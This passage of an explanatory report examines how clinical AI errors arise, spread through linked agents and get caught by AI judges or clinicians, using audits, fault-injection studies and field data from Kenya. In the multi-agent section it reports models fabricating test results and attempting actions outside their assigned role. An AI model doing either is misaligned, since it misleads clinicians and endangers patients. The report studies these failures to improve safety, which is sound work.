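Knowing each patient's final diagnosis helps the raters notice dangers the system overlooked, but it may also make earlier uncertainty look like carelessness. They otherwise see only the evidence available at the checkpoint, and they are told not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. These instructions may not fully remove hindsight bias.

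### From ratings to a rate

An AI judge scored every decision in all 1,289 trajectories, and people with clinical backgrounds scored 300 of them. Three of ten annotators independently rated each decision, and the median became the reference rating. A senior physician decided the rating for the 23.0% of decisions where the scores were far apart or an annotator disputed a critical action. The three senior physicians are also authors of the study and helped define its criteria, so the reference ratings are not fully independent of the research team.

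Chen and colleagues deliberately sampled more of the trajectories that the judge had flagged, then used weights to undo the imbalance. If clinicians rate one in ten trajectories of some type, each one gets a weight of 10. The share of acceptable final diagnoses that a system reached through a potentially unsafe step is

Σ wEU / Σ wE

where w is the weight, E is 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if at least one earlier decision was potentially unsafe and 0 otherwise.

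Suppose the judge flags 40 of 100 trajectories and clears 60. Clinicians rate four of the flagged trajectories and two of the cleared ones.

| Trajectory | AI judge | w | E | U | wE | wEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Flagged | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Flagged | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Flagged | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cleared | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
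| 6 | Cleared | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 90 | 20 |

The weighted share of correct diagnoses with an unsafe step is 20/90, or 22%. Without the weights it would be two out of five, or 40%, because the sample over-represents flagged trajectories. Trajectory 4 was unsafe but is excluded because its final diagnosis was wrong. If the clinicians had found an unsafe step in trajectory 6, the result would have been 50/90, or 56%. The study's actual weights are less uneven, but this sensitivity to a few ratings helps explain its wide intervals.

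### Unsafe routes to acceptable diagnoses

The table gives the results for trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets. An intermediate decision is any decision before the last checkpoint.

| Source | Intermediate decisions per case | At least one potentially unsafe | At least one unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 3.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
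| MIMIC-IV | 4.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 1.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

In the Chinese hospital, 11.3% of these trajectories included a decision with severe potential harm.

The three sources are hard to compare. The strongest models ran only on the Chinese cases, and for the three single models that ran on all three sources, the figure for the Chinese cases was 63.6%. Longer stays also give a system more chances to fail. If every decision had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, a case with two intermediate decisions would have a 36% chance of containing at least one unsafe one, and a case with five would have a 67% chance. A hospital that compares systems should therefore use the same cases for all of them and report the rate per decision as well.

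The systems ranked differently on accuracy than on safety. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe step. Google's Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its route there was more often unsafe. Clinicians did not rate enough trajectories from each system, so the figures for individual systems rely on an extra assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that when the AI judge gave trajectories the same label, the clinicians' ratings did not depend on which system produced them.

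The most common failure that clinicians identified in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action, which accounted for 42.0% of failures, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which used the records of 405 patients, models often left out required actions during follow-up. Their decisions improved when the request specified what the answer should cover. Some omissions may therefore depend on how people ask for advice as well as on what a model knows, and ClinTraj's rate could change with a different prompt.

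It is also unclear how human doctors would score, because Chen and colleagues did not rate the care that the patients actually received. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes such ratings for intensive care. Senior physicians reviewed 94 stays, knowing what happened later, and rated 5.19% of 2,196 recorded clinical actions as potentially harmful. For the AI systems in that study, between 8.0% and 47.3% of recommendations matched an action that the physicians had marked as dangerous. The comparison is rough, because software did the matching for the AI systems and the 5.19% leaves out anything the clinicians failed to do. But it suggests that an audit like ClinTraj would find some unsafe steps in ordinary care.

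### What happens after a correction

A second audit tested whether feedback can return a system to a safe route. Chen and colleagues took the first decision in a trajectory that the AI judge considered a serious failure, kept everything before it fixed, and ran the next two checkpoints four times with different feedback. In one run the system received no feedback, and in another it was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In a third it received a structured correction with the problem, the right action and the reason, and in a fourth it received the same content as ordinary prose. Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which feedback preceded each continuation.

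| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% (17.0–32.0) | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% (18.0–33.1) | 19.7% (13.6–27.6) |
| Structured correction | 73.6% (65.2–80.6) | 30.2% (22.8–38.8) |

A rejection with no explanation worked about as well as no feedback. The format of a detailed correction made little difference, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of errors.

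Detailed corrections worked much better overall than bare rejections, even though new problems were more common after them. At the next checkpoint, 56.0% of cases given a detailed correction had a defensible decision with the error gone and nothing potentially unsafe in it, compared with 15.0% of cases given a bare rejection. By the end of the second checkpoint, though, only 39.6% of cases given a detailed correction had been repaired without a new unsafe problem. New problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a detailed correction than after a bare rejection, with an interval from 1.9 to 19.1, so the true effect could be quite small.

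One possible cause is that corrections go out of date. For example, a correction on Monday might tell the system to start a blood thinner, and a test on Tuesday might show that the patient is bleeding. If the system keeps following Monday's correction, it makes a new error. In the study, claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. That leaves most of the new problems unexplained. A correction might also prompt a system to recommend more actions, which gives it more chances to recommend a harmful one. Shen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave GPT-5.4 a better memory of each patient's stay. The model found more of the right actions, but the dangerous share of its recommendations rose from 23.4% to 47.3%.

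The clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events. In the other 66, the feedback targeted a decision that may have been acceptable. Results were similar when only the 84 confirmed errors were counted, with new problems 11.0 points more common after a structured correction. AI also drafted the corrections, and the annotators considered 72.0% of them clinically valid. A doctor who knew the patient might write better corrections and could update them as new results came in.

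### How reliable are the harm ratings?

The AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' reference ratings put the figure at 23.5%. A common measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases where the two raters agree, and p_e is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. As in NOHARM, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge and the clinicians, p_e is 0.5 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.765 = 0.5. Their kappa was 0.21, so they agreed on about 60% of decisions.

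These figures imply that the clinicians confirmed only about a third of the unsafe decisions the judge flagged, and that the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions the clinicians considered unsafe. Halving the judge's rate would give roughly the right total but would not correct its errors about which decisions were unsafe. Some of the misses may be omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes detect omissions only slightly better than chance.

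AI judges are not always too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had four judges assess whether chatbots responded with suitable caution when a question lacked important details. The judges approved 66% to 84% of 50 responses, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), however, a panel of AI judges mostly gave lower scores than clinicians. AI judges can differ even on the same trajectories. On those from the Chinese hospital, ClinTraj's main judge found an unsafe step behind 98.0% of acceptable diagnoses, and another AI judge found one behind 74.5%. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction factor from one study to another judge or task.

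Clinicians also disagree with each other. In a pilot, all ten ClinTraj annotators rated the same 50 decisions, which the judge had flagged as first errors. Their multi-rater kappa was 0.16 on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm.

A low kappa can exaggerate disagreement when one label is very common. If two raters each call 90% of decisions safe, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If each calls half the decisions safe, the same 85% gives 0.70. But on a related measure, the main study also found weak agreement on harm (0.23, compared with 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable).

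Choosing different doctors would probably not reduce disagreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of AI answers to health questions. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and 81.8% remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the grading criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Early checkpoints in ClinTraj necessarily lack context, so some disagreement there may be unavoidable.

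The physicians in RealICU agreed much more closely, but Shen and colleagues dropped the periods on which the physicians disagreed. This makes the scores cleaner but removes some of the cases in which a doctor would most need help.

Rating errors matter more for a whole trajectory than for a single decision. If raters wrongly marked 10% of safe decisions as unsafe, a completely safe trajectory with four decisions would have a 34% chance of being counted as unsafe. Taking the median of three ratings reduces this problem, but the 55.2% still depends on how this group of clinicians distinguished mild from moderate harm.

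### What a replayed record leaves out

In a replay, the patient's condition depends on what the real doctors did. If the system recommends discharge on the second day, the patient is still on the ward at the third checkpoint, with new test results and the benefit of treatment the system never ordered. Because the system rereads its earlier decisions, the replay can show it building on its own mistake, but not the patient getting worse as a result.

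The replay can also be unfair to a system. If the system orders a sensible test that the real doctors never performed, it gets no result, so its next decision may look poorly informed.

Some benchmarks fill this gap with simulated results, often from a language model that knows the final diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested whether such simulators reveal the diagnosis. Telling the simulators the diagnosis barely changed how strongly their laboratory results pointed to it. The case descriptions were a much bigger problem. Four language models named the right disease category in 25.4% of cases from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% from a typical benchmark summary, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge note, which a doctor writes once the diagnosis is known. Removing disease names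 did not narrow the difference in accuracy. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because the reconstruction lacks the history that a doctor takes at the bedside.

ClinTraj's MIMIC-IV cases draw on the admission sections of discharge notes, so those systems may also have been given some information written with hindsight. Diagnoses recorded at discharge can also include conditions that nobody could have known about at admission. *EarlyDx* (2026) therefore checks every diagnosis against the evidence available at admission.

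ClinTraj's MIMIC-IV sample includes only patients who survived, avoided intensive care and stayed in hospital for two to eight days, so the audit excludes those whose care went disastrously wrong. Like NOHARM, the audit reuses a small set of cases (300 for 1,289 trajectories), so it can easily miss rare combinations of circumstances.

In the invented anticoagulant case, this kind of audit could estimate only the chance that the AI makes the first error, which the example sets at 5%. The later percentages depend on doctors and patients, whom the replay doesn't include. But a hospital can run the audit on its own discharge records and, if the system's discharge advice does badly, withhold that function before any patient depends on it.

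## What happens to an error when several AI components are linked?

A hospital may use one AI tool to choose tests, another to interpret the results and a third to suggest a diagnosis. The error rate of each tool isn't enough to work out the error rate of the whole chain, because the tools may fail on the same patients, and a tool that works well alone may do something unexpected with another tool's output. If the last tool's output goes back into the first, an error can also grow with every cycle.

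### Barriers that fail together

Suppose three barriers stand between an AI error and the patient, and each one lets 10% of errors through. If the barriers fail independently, 1 in 1,000 errors reaches the patient (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that one patient in ten is hard, perhaps because the record is incomplete. Each barrier fails 55% of the time for these patients and 5% of the time for everyone else. The average failure rate of each barrier is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. But the chance that all three fail is now

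0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.01664 + 0.00011 = 0.01675

which is about 1 in 60. The barriers don't influence each other in this example. They fail together only because they find the same patients hard. In terms of the probability chain for the anticoagulant case, the second barrier fails for 10% of all errors but for 32.5% of those that got past the first, and the third fails for 51.5% of those that got past both.

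This also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Average failure rate of each barrier | All barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 60 |
| Add a fourth barrier of the same kind | 10% | 1 in 109 |
| Remove every failure among the easier patients | 5.5% | 1 in 60 |
| Reduce failures among the hard patients from 55% to 40% | 8.5% | 1 in 154 |

If the barriers had been independent, the fourth one would have lowered the rate to 1 in 10,000. A supplier could also nearly halve its product's average failure rate without making patients noticeably safer.

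The numbers above are invented, but AI models do tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. They classed a wrong answer as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly harm a patient. On average, the models chose a high-risk answer for 12.0% of the questions, but on each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models did so.

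Wind and colleagues also let groups of three models vote. When the models were given only the question, all three chose the same wrong answer 5.9% of the time, averaged over four groups. If three models with the average error rate of all 34 (26.5%) made errors independently, they would all be wrong only 1.9% of the time, often with different wrong answers. On average, the vote was no better than the best model in the group.

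Using models from different developers may reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had more errors in common when they came from the same developer or were individually more accurate, so choosing the strongest model for every role could make the models less independent as barriers to error. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that teams of diagnostic models gained mainly from mixing vendors, not from adding more agents built on the same model. However, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) points out that no way of combining answers can help with a question on which every model fails.

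Components can also share an error because they read the same input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false information in teams of AI agents that answered general-knowledge questions. When only one agent received the error, the teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the error reached every agent that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The outdated medication list in the anticoagulant case would be a shared input of this kind if several tools read it.

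### The best components in a worse system

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining the best component for each task produces the best system. It used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The models tested are now old, so the study's percentages don't show how current systems would perform.

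The researchers split diagnosis into choosing tests, labelling laboratory results as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diseases. They set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and used half of the rest to find the best of eight models for each task. They then tested complete systems on the remaining 1,190 cases.

| | Best model for each task | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses tests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
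| Interprets laboratory results | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Makes the diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Cases with too little information gathered | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Cases with invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Gemini had diagnosed 78% of the earlier cases correctly when it ordered its own tests, but in the team it depended on GPT-4o for them. In 165 cases it tried to order more tests, which its role did not allow, and it reported test results that nobody had supplied just as often. Of the 174 cases that only the other system diagnosed correctly, 81 involved invented results and 63 involved too little information.

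Bedi and colleagues attribute the invented results to gaps in the information that reached the diagnosing model. Such gaps can't explain all of them, because the researchers found too little information in only 84 cases, about half the number with invented results. They also suspect that models from different developers format their output in ways the next model handles badly. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the format.

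The result is also less paradoxical than the title suggests. GPT-4o won the first role because it covered many of the recommended types of test while ordering few tests in total. Across all the systems, this measure had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis (−0.06), so winning on it didn't mean that GPT-4o found what the diagnosing model needed. The 77.4% was also the highest score among 26 multi-agent systems on the test cases, so some of the lead is probably luck. Even so, the system built from the best components was more accurate than only two of the other 25.

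Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models, but *MDIA* (2026) describes a similar case in a newer diagnostic pipeline. Replacing the model that does the reasoning seemed to lower the pipeline's score in one version but improved it in the next, after the developers had changed how the pipeline handled conversations with several messages. The paper recommends testing such changes together. Even pipelines with a final check need to be tested as a whole. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) found that errors persisted in the output of pipelines with a fact-checking step.

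The evidence on mixing models is less consistent. In Bedi and colleagues' study, systems with three different models tended to do worse than the others, but in the mixed-vendor study, mixing models helped. Mixing could plausibly help when models give second opinions and hurt when each model builds on another's output.

Tests of separate components are more useful if they measure how each one responds to errors in its input. If one agent passes on 80% of an error's effect and the next passes on 50%, together they should pass on about 40%. Yu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that included four kinds of error and the actual connections between agents. Its predictions put the test conditions in nearly the right order of vulnerability, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections.

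It was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. An engineer could use such measurements to decide which system to repair first, but not to calculate how often a system will fail.

### When an error comes back around

In the systems described so far, an error travels in one direction, but in a feedback loop a component's output eventually affects its own later input. Suppose an AI referral tool fails to flag that a patient needs a specialist. The scheduling tool books no appointment, so no specialist's note enters the record. At the next visit, the referral tool has less information and is more likely to make the same error again.

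*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates a loop of five administrative tools for primary care, which handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. Its cascade amplification factor compares the total error in the linked tools with the sum of their individual errors. A value of 1 means the two are equal, a value below 1 means the errors partly cancel, and a value above 1 means the total exceeds the sum.

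| Configuration | Amplification factor (interval) |
|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 (0.458–0.540) |
| All five tools, no feedback | 1.009 (0.925–1.099) |
| All five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 (2.032–2.486) |

If simple addition gave ten units of error, these factors would give about five, ten and 22. The study set a factor of 1.2 in advance as the threshold for clinical relevance, and only the version with feedback exceeded it. The study links the change to Perrow's idea of interactive complexity.

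These results all come from a simulation of 1,000 synthetic patients, which the study ran 100 times. Some inputs came from published research on real tools and billing, including a 2% increase in billed work, an 8-point shift towards more expensive visit codes and a 28% error rate in triage. None of these figures measures how strongly one tool's errors affect the next, so the strength of the loop is an assumption. The narrow intervals reflect variation between runs and can't show whether the model's assumptions are right.

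That assumption matters a lot. In the simplest possible loop, each cycle returns a share g of the previous cycle's error e, and the total is

e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the total is twice the original error. At 0.9 it is 10 times the original, at 0.95 it is 20 times, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. When g is close to 1, a small mistake in estimating it can therefore double the estimated total.

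In a follow-up simulation, *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a small disturbance repeated over many cycles did more damage than a single larger one without feedback. The repeated disturbance was also larger in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The first study concludes that regulating each tool is necessary but not enough, and that the feedback between tools is the most important thing to govern. The simulation is a good reason to look for feedback loops in real clinics, but determining how strong they are would require measurements there.

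### How fault injection works

Researchers can study the links between components more directly by planting an error and following it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as a long-standing practice in engineering. A typical test has five steps:

1. Run the system on a task without a fault and record the result. This is the clean run.
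2. Repeat the task with one known error at one known step, such as another patient's identifier in a request for laboratory results. Keep everything else the same.
3. Let the system continue, and record whether the error reaches the final answer or the patient's record and whether any check catches it.
4. Compare the result with the clean run.
5. Make a harmless change to some other runs, to find out whether the system or its checks react to any change at all.

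The clean run matters because AI agents often fail without any help. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one value in an agent's first request to a simulated tool, for example by substituting another patient or city. The experiment compared 1,085 pairs of runs on weather, calendar and medical tasks, using older models. With the fault, 74.5% of runs failed, but 52.4% had failed without it. In 286 pairs only the run with the fault failed, and in 47 only the clean run did, so the estimated effect is

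(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22 percentage points.

In 157 of those 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the request with the right value. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result for a chain of agents that planned, acted and reviewed, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

Gurram's results also show two ways to misread such a test. A panel of three AI judges scored the same pairs and found an effect of only 2.5 points, mainly because it marked most answers wrong with or without the fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost immune because it used no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planned fault, so there was usually no request to corrupt.

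### Faults in the record system

Two studies from November 2026 use fault injection to test agents in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the system's responses to see whether the agents could still complete their tasks. Each agent took 806 tests.

| Fault | What the agent encounters | Tests |
|---|---|---|
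| Changed interface | The system rejects a search term and documents a different one | 152 |
| Temporary outage | A request returns an error | 255 |
| Outdated information | A search returns an old result | 71 |
| Wrong patient | A search returns another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result conflicts with the final one | 104 |
| Unclear outcome | The system times out without confirming whether it saved an entry | 120 |

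Zhan and colleagues tested eight fairly small, openly available models, one of them in two modes. A run succeeded only if the answer was right and the record contained all the required changes and no forbidden ones. On tasks that an agent had completed without a fault, it failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests with a fault, depending on the model. These rates cover all the planned tests, including any in which the agent never reached the affected step.

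Retrying after an error is a sensible rule that can backfire when a system times out. In half of the timeout tests, the system had saved the entry before it timed out, and in the other half it had not, but the agent saw the same message in both cases. When told to retry after errors, one model created duplicates in 51 of the 60 tests where the entry had been saved, compared with five without the rule. If the entry is a medication order, a duplicate could lead to a double dose.

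Zhan and colleagues also built a safeguard, MedGuard, which sits between the agent and the record system. It repeats doubtful searches, checks that results belong to the right patient, and compares the record before and after any save whose outcome is unclear. With MedGuard, no model created a duplicate in those 60 tests. On tasks that the models could do without faults, the share completed safely rose by between 13.7 and 46.6 percentage points.

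But a safeguard is another linked component, and it can fail too. In 202 tests that required a change to the record, adding MedGuard reduced forbidden changes from 67 to five for one model (Gemma) but increased them from 125 to 174 for another (Llama). When saved entries were slow to appear, all four models tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tests. On a separate set of tasks, MedGuard eliminated one model's 12 forbidden changes, partly because the model completed fewer tests (297 of 732, down from 481).

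### Which planted errors do checkers catch?

The other November study, by Ghafouri, tested the checkers instead of the agents. Ghafouri made 416 copies from 193 correct runs and planted one error in each copy. Six AI judges then assessed every run separately. Ghafouri compared the judges with the benchmark's own grader, which has the reference answers, and with a program that applies fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory check before certain orders.

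The table shows the percentage of errors that each method caught. The judges saw all of the agent's actions and reasoning, as well as the record system's responses.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based program | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
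| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

A high detection rate alone can mislead, because a judge that flags every run will catch every error. Ghafouri therefore subtracted the rate of false alarms on the matching correct runs:

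Δ = P(flag | planted error) − P(flag | clean run)

A judge that flags everything has a Δ of 0, and a perfect judge has a Δ of 1. When the judges had only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and Δ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged. When they had the full run and instructions to check each step, Δ rose to 0.75 over all errors, and the share of correct runs they flagged fell to 6%.

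The harmless controls were 60 correct runs with a trivial edit, such as a different order of fields or an extra zero after a decimal. If the judges had been reacting to signs of editing, they would have flagged these too. The edits made little difference, which suggests that the judges were responding to the clinical errors.

The judges tended to miss the same errors, much as in the example of the three barriers. Individual judges caught 84% of the errors on average. If they had missed errors independently, a majority vote would have missed at most 6%, but it missed 13%. For misreported values, the majority vote caught only 35%, while individual judges caught 49%. In some of these cases, the contradiction between the value and the record appeared in a judge's explanation, but the verdict was still "safe".

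Adding the rule-based program to the judges helped more than adding another judge would have, even though the program was the weakest of the three methods on its own. It missed 29% of the errors, including every wrong code, but the judges caught all the wrong codes. Together, the program and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors, about what two independent checks with miss rates of 29% and 13% would catch (1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 96%).

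These rates do not carry over directly to a hospital. More than two-thirds of the main test runs contained an error, far more than expected in practice. Ghafouri calculated that if only 1% of runs contained an error, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Most of the runs with medication orders were scripted, and no clinician reviewed the ratings of potential harm.

The study did find one type of planted error occurring naturally. The rule-based program flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this decision.

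### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Fault injection can test only errors that somebody has thought of. The military report suggests that testers aim to cover a published list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. This is better than relying on a tester's imagination, but a system could pass a test for every item and still fail in a way that isn't on the list.

A fault list also depends on where its designers expected trouble. Zhan and colleagues corrupted the record system's responses, and Ghafouri altered what agents did and reported. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning, for example by swapping steps or changing numbers. In the anticoagulant case, the record itself is wrong. Because MedGuard treats the authoritative record as correct, it would look up the medication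 list again and find the same outdated line. A hospital could also plant that fault, but someone would have to think of it first.

Combinations of faults are harder still to test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of agents on general tasks and traced each failure to its origin, typically five recorded steps before the first symptom. In 26 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed. Both November studies mostly planted one fault at a time. With eight kinds of fault and five places to put each, there are 40 single faults to test, but 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three.

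## How often do clinicians stop an AI error before it reaches the patient?

In most uses of clinical AI, a clinician is supposed to catch the software's errors. In the invented anticoagulant case, the hospital doctor stopped an assumed 60% of them. To measure the real rate, researchers have to identify the AI's errors and count how many the clinician rejected or corrected. Few studies have done this in routine care. One that did, in Kenya, gives a rate of about 42%.

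### A safety review in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its record system that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the officer is free to ignore. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which officers had used the button.

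Kenyan physicians recruited for the study compared the officer's original notes, the advice and the final record. They found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

| What the officer did with the harmful advice | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it fully | 25 | 22% |
| Adopted it partly | 42 | 37% |
| Did not act on it | 48 | 42% |

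The interception rate is 48/115, or 41.7%. For a proportion p based on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 33% to 51%. The exact method that Agweyu and colleagues used gives 32.6% to 51.3%. It matters more how one counts the 42 recommendations that officers partly adopted. If the officers dropped the dangerous part every time, the rate would be 78%.

The 48 may also include recommendations whose danger the officer never noticed. In 62% of all consultations, officers changed nothing in response to the model. An officer who never read the advice would be counted as stopping every error, so an interception rate means little without the rate at which clinicians accept good advice.

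In Kenya that rate was low. The officers' original notes raised a safety concern in 547 consultations. The model's advice led officers to reduce the risk in 118 of them, fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results do not.) In another 362, officers kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice from the model. Officers acted on about a quarter of the helpful warnings (118 of 480) and more than half of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115).

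Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice, but part of the difference may come from how adoption was counted. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. Leaving the notes unchanged would seem to count as adopting harmful advice of this kind but as ignoring good advice. A general reluctance to edit the notes would then be enough to make the two rates differ. The ratings are also uncertain because most records had only one reviewer, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

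The 42% is the rate at which officers kept harmful advice out of the final record, which may differ from the rate at which they kept it from patients. Harmful advice in the record may never reach the patient, because the clinic doesn't have the drug or the patient doesn't take it. An officer might also pass on bad advice aloud without writing it down. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful cases and found no adverse outcomes, but a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in Penda's records. A later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' outcomes directly.

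### Planted errors and automation bias

The reviewers in Kenya had to judge which advice was harmful. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know exactly what a clinician should catch.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address a given error adequately, an interception rate of only 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

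Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Qazi and colleagues measured it in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half saw error-free recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

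Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each physician's likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval about 8 to 20). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was also right less often with the planted errors (76.1% against 90.5%).

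These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial doesn't yield an interception rate, because only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and physicians who never saw an error can't be counted as having stopped it. Since both groups had access to AI, the trial also can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice.

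It is easier to measure how often physicians catch AI errors if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians first answer exam-style questions alone, then read an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources, and then keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%, interval 51.0–78.4).

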